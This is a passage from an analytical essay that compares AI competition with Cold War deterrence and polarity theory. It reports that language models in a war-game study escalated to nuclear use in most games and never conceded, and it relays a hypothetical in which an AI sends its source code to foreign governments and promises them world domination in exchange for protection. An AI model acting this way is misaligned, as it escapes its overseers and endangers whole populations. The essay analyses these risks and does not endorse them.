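The simulation cannot show how states would behave. A language model does not risk its life in a nuclear war or have to persuade a cabinet, and each model made every decision for its country alone. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games, and no model chose any of the eight concessions available. In the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, both Khrushchev and Kennedy made concessions. Payne also cites an earlier study by Max Lamparth and colleagues, in which language models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China.

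The study is better evidence about AI advisers than about states. A government that tested GPT-5.2 only in crises without a deadline could have mistaken it for a cautious adviser.

### Learning from one Cold War

Copeland objected that the case for bipolar stability rested on a single example, the Cold War. Writers on AI use that example for more purposes. Hendrycks and colleagues treat it as both a model for deterrence by sabotage and a warning. They recall the slogan "Better dead than Red" and suggest that officials in an AI race might likewise accept a double-digit risk of losing control rather than fall behind, in a passage that Rendall and colleagues quote. The Cold War can support both points because its leaders made both reckless and cautious decisions.

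The Cold War's peaceful ending also affects how people remember it. Payne raises the possibility of survivorship bias, since we can study only crises between nuclear powers that ended without nuclear use. Suppose the annual risk of nuclear war was either 0.1 per cent or 1 per cent, and we initially think both equally likely. The chance of eighty years without nuclear war would be about 92 per cent at the lower risk and 45 per cent at the higher. After such a period, we should put the chance of the lower risk at about 67 per cent. This is some evidence that the danger was small, but it leaves a one-in-three chance that the annual risk was 1 per cent.

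Survivorship bias would weaken the evidence further only if a nuclear war would have left nobody to study it. A war in 1962 would have killed a vast number of people, but historians in Argentina, for example, might well have lived to write about the failure of deterrence. The problem is more serious for an AI disaster that killed everyone, because no such failure could ever appear in the historical record.

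Rendall and colleagues worry that apparent success in aligning AI could lead to complacency, as they think it has with nuclear deterrence. They write that states behave as if deterrence will succeed for ever, although its eventual failure is a statistical near-certainty. Failure is nearly certain only if the annual risk does not fall too quickly. At a constant 0.1 per cent a year, the chance of failure within a thousand years is about 63 per cent and keeps rising. If the risk started at 0.1 per cent a year but halved every century, the chance that deterrence would ever fail would be only about 18 per cent. Nobody has shown that the risk is falling this fast, but they have to assume that it is not.

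The Cold War also gave both sides time to learn. Thirteen years passed between the first Soviet bomb and the Cuban missile crisis, and another ten before the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. Rendall and colleagues note that the superpowers developed methods for managing nuclear risk over decades, and nothing comparable yet exists for AI more advanced than people. If AI goes from human level to far beyond it within months, its owners will not have decades to work out the rules. People who hope for a standoff like that of the 1970s are relying on the safest part of the Cold War, which came after several crises that could have ended in war.

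The comparison may also make the present look more like the Cold War than it is. Rendall and colleagues do not yet see the level of secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race. A government that copied those controls because it expected a Cold War would make the two periods more alike.

### What AI writers changed on purpose

Writers on AI deliberately changed the assumption about how quickly power can shift. Waltz expected new great powers to grow over decades, as China has. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* describes a feedback loop in which an early lead in AI speeds up the development of better AI and other technologies. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which more than half of the AI researchers gave at least even odds that technological progress would become over ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming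 people at most tasks.

If power shifted ten times as fast, a rise like China's since 2000 would take less than three years. A government would have little time to find allies or build new submarines, and its fear of decline would become more urgent. Waltz's reasoning about balancing would not be refuted, but states would lack the time to balance. Such a fast shift also depends on production keeping pace with invention. Rendall and colleagues acknowledge the objection that even brilliant inventions have to go through procurement and production before they can change anything.

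For the same reason, AI writers pay more attention to the length of a lead. Polarity theorists usually compared shares of capability at one date, such as each country's military spending in a given year. Bostrom and later Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein asked how many days or months one project is ahead, and whether that is long enough to act. Two countries can look equal today even if one will be far ahead in six months. Measuring the lead in time can capture that, but it isn't much help in judging what the leader could do with it. Wohlforth's comparisons of capability and Wohlstetter's questions about what would survive an attack are still useful for that.

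The third deliberate change was to include powers that are not states, as Bostrom did when he defined the singleton. Rendall and colleagues quote Lukas Gloor's suggestion that an AI without territory or an army could send its source code and engineering instructions to foreign governments, promising to help them achieve world domination. The AI could then gain a state's protection without being a state itself. Polarity theory has no obvious place for such an AI, because the theory would count the government that accepted the offer as the power.

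AI could weaken anarchy without putting any authority above states. Rendall and colleagues note that it might help countries monitor arms-control agreements and make binding commitments. If machines could enforce promises that no authority now can, rivals could keep an agreement without trusting each other or giving up their independence. But a country could also use AI to bind itself to a threat. The Soviet "dead hand" system, a precedent for automating the decision to launch nuclear weapons, shows that a government may want a threat to be carried out with no one left to reconsider it.
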